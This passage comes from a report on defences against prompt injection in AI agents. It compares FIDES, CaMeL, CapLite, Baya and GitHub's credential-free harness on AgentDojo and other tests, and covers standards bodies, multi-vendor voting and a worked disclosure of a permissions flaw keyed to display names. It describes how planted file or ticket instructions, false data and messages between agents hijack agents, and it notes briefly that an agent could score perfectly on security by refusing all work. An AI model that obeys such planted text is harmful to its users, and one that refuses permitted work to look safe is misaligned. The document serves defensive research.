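Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and chat tasks while reading text that attackers have planted. Attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and never against FIDES with the checks on. But when nobody was attacking the agent, its completion rate also fell, from 75.0 to 59.0 percent for office tasks and from 98.8 to 52.5 percent for banking. Many of the lost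 banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks are meant to prevent. Switching to OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41 to 68 percent.

In November 2026, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, compared several such defences on 15 openly available models, most of them small. The table shows averages on AgentDojo. (Tokens are the units of text that a model processes.)

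| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

In Progent, the agent's own model writes the policy that limits its actions, and those policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. CaMeL was much safer, but small models often wrote programs that wouldn't run, and one model did so in 68 percent of runs. CapLite instead takes its policy from the tools' descriptions. It fixes the list of changes before the agent reads any outside text and allows a change only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target exactly. When the target appears only in outside text, the agent has to ask the user.

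The loss of usefulness isn't inevitable. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built a web agent called Baya that writes its whole program before it sees any website content. It completed 77.8 percent of 581 tasks, compared with 66.7 percent for an ordinary agent that could use the same sites' programming interfaces. In a separate security test, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2 percent succeeded against the ordinary agent. But Baya took 327 seconds per task instead of 87, and the researchers had to build a documented interface for each website by hand. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, for agents that operate a screen, making the same separation useful took about as much engineering as building earlier agents of this kind.

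These designs protect the choice of actions but not the accuracy of the values. A hostile ticket can still produce a false summary, and Chow and colleagues note that a dishonest seller could still get an agent to buy a counterfeit. The tracking also has to be complete. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that planted false data succeeded in 23.1 percent of tests against CaMeL's normal tracking but in none against a stricter version. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that labels that track data but not the program's branches aren't enough for every plan. *SPA* (2026) notes that with richer policies, the guarantee depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Vendors who write those policies separately could therefore all leave out the same rule.

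Coding agents are harder to protect because data the model produces can later run as code. If the isolated model writes a patch after reading a hostile ticket, the harness can store the patch as data, but running the tests executes it. A coding harness therefore still needs a sandbox without credentials, and someone should review the code before it leaves the sandbox.

GitHub has deployed a looser version for agents that run automatically on projects. *Under the hood* (2026) describes a harness designed on the assumption that attackers will fool the agent. The agent can read the project but holds no credentials and can only propose changes. After it stops, ordinary software discards any type of change that the workflow doesn't allow, limits the number of changes (to three pull requests, for example), and removes secrets. An injection can still influence which permitted changes the agent proposes.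 GitHub acknowledges that agents without secrets are less useful, partly because coding work needs broad access to compilers and scripts. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) is still a working draft (version 1.29.8, dated 1 October).

FIDES has been an experimental option in Microsoft's Agent Framework since May, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Developers have to label their own data sources, and the framework treats any tool without a label as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label gets no protection from that tool's output. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead, which would be safer but would block more legitimate actions.

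### Common tests and security requirements

The best-known security list for agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP, a non-profit software-security group, released in December 2025. OWASP (2025) says more than 100 experts contributed to it. The list gives vendors common names for risks such as hijacking an agent's goal, but it isn't a pass-or-fail test for products.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, worked with Anthropic and MCP's maintainers on recommendations for using MCP securely. CoSAI (2026) also proposes changes to the protocol itself. *MCPSECBENCH* (2025) provides a common test bench for the programs on both sides of an MCP connection and reports security gaps across the ecosystem.

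Failing the MCP project's own test suite has the clearest consequences. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sorts the software kits into three tiers. A Tier 1 kit must pass every applicable test and fix critical bugs, including serious vulnerabilities, within seven days. Tier 2 requires an 80 percent pass rate and allows two weeks for those fixes, while Tier 3 has no minimum pass rate. The project can move a kit from Tier 1 to Tier 2 if any test fails continuously for four weeks.

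These tests check whether a kit follows the specification, so they can't catch a hazard that the specification allows. A kit could pass all of them and still start any program that a configuration entry names. The tests also don't cover the products that developers build with the kits.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the initiative began in February 2026. The law firm Pillsbury lists testing and assurance among the initiative's subjects and expects that the initiative may influence what buyers require from suppliers. NIST doesn't seem to have published finished security requirements for agents yet.

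Whatever test a buyer relies on, the results should include task performance as well as the attack success rate, because an agent could otherwise get a perfect security score by refusing to do anything. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting both, along with the model and harness versions and the permissions.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these lists or tests makes shared flaws less common. A study could compare products released before and after a rule, but it would need a large sample. Suppose six of ten earlier products have a flaw and three of ten later ones do. If the rule had no effect, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 18 percent of the time.

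### Using agents from several vendors

A buyer can have several agents vote on each action or give them separate work. Voting can keep one agent's mistake from affecting the result, as it did for the coding agents' radar programs. Separate work gives an attacker more agents to target. The table shows the chance that an injection leads to a harmful action if it has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of three agents.

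| How the agents' failures are related | One agent | Majority vote of three | Three agents working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Half from a common cause | 10% | 5.8% | 19.2% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Voting therefore helps most when the agents have little in common, which is also when running them separately is most dangerous. The middle row assumes that half of each agent's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail. The table also assumes that all three agents read the injection and that fooled agents choose the same harmful action.

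Voting works only if the agents propose actions and ordinary software carries out the winning one. If each agent can use credentials before the vote, the attacker needs to fool only one of them. Short answers, such as whether to approve a payment, are also easier to vote on than code changes, because two correct patches may look different. The buyer must also pay for three agents, and disagreements may leave some tasks unfinished.

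Agents that pass messages to one another give attackers another route. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested a system of six agents. Restricting each agent to the tools its role required eliminated attempts to gain extra privileges through another agent. Combined with three other defences, this restriction cut the overall success rate of injections from 31.2 to 4.2 percent.

For most buyers, the best reason to have a second vendor is to be able to switch if the first leaves a flaw unrepaired. The second product should have no credentials until the buyer needs it, so that it doesn't give attackers another way in. The buyer should also check that the second product doesn't contain the same vulnerable component. Critics of the Windows monoculture worried about mass failure, and companies can reduce that risk by choosing different agents from one another, even if each runs only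 one.

### A worked decision

Suppose an agent tool asks users for permission before it sends data to an outside service, then stores their answer under the service's display name. Another service with the same name would then get the same permission. An investigator tests eight products, A to H, for this flaw. A, B, C and D have it because they use the same permissions library. E, F and G have it in code that their vendors wrote separately. H stores a verified identity for each service and does not have the flaw.

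The investigator should begin with the library. If A to D have 60 percent of all users and E to G have 30 percent, fixing the library can protect two-thirds of the affected users. The fix is to store the service's verified identity, as H does. A, B and C can install the new version, but D's developers copied the library into their own code and have to merge the change by hand. Fixing A to G therefore takes five code changes: one in the library and one each in D, E, F and G.

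Existing permissions complicate the switch to the safer default. They contain only names, so the library can't determine which service the user originally approved. Keeping them would avoid new prompts but leave every existing user exposed. The library should discard them and prompt the user again the next time they contact each service. Someone with six approved services would see six extra prompts, probably spread over several days, which is a reasonable inconvenience for closing the flaw.

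Because the library's fix would point attackers to the same mistake in E, F and G, the investigator should tell the maintainer and all seven affected vendors together and propose one release date. Under the CVE rules, the flaw in the library's code would normally get one CVE number covering A to D, and E, F and G would each get their own.

Repairing the seven products won't stop another team from making the same mistake. After the release, the investigator should publish the rule that permission for one service must never apply to another, along with a test that uses two harmless services that share a name. H should also be checked with several versions of the test, since it may have passed the original one by luck. MCP's maintainers could add the rule to their specification and test the official kits against it, but someone would still have to test finished products.

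Retraining a model wouldn't fix this flaw, because the harness stores the permission. An injection could still persuade the agent to contact the wrong service, so vendors should also limit what data the agent can send without a new approval. If G isn't ready by the release date, its users can protect themselves by deleting their saved permissions and approving each transfer individually until the update arrives.
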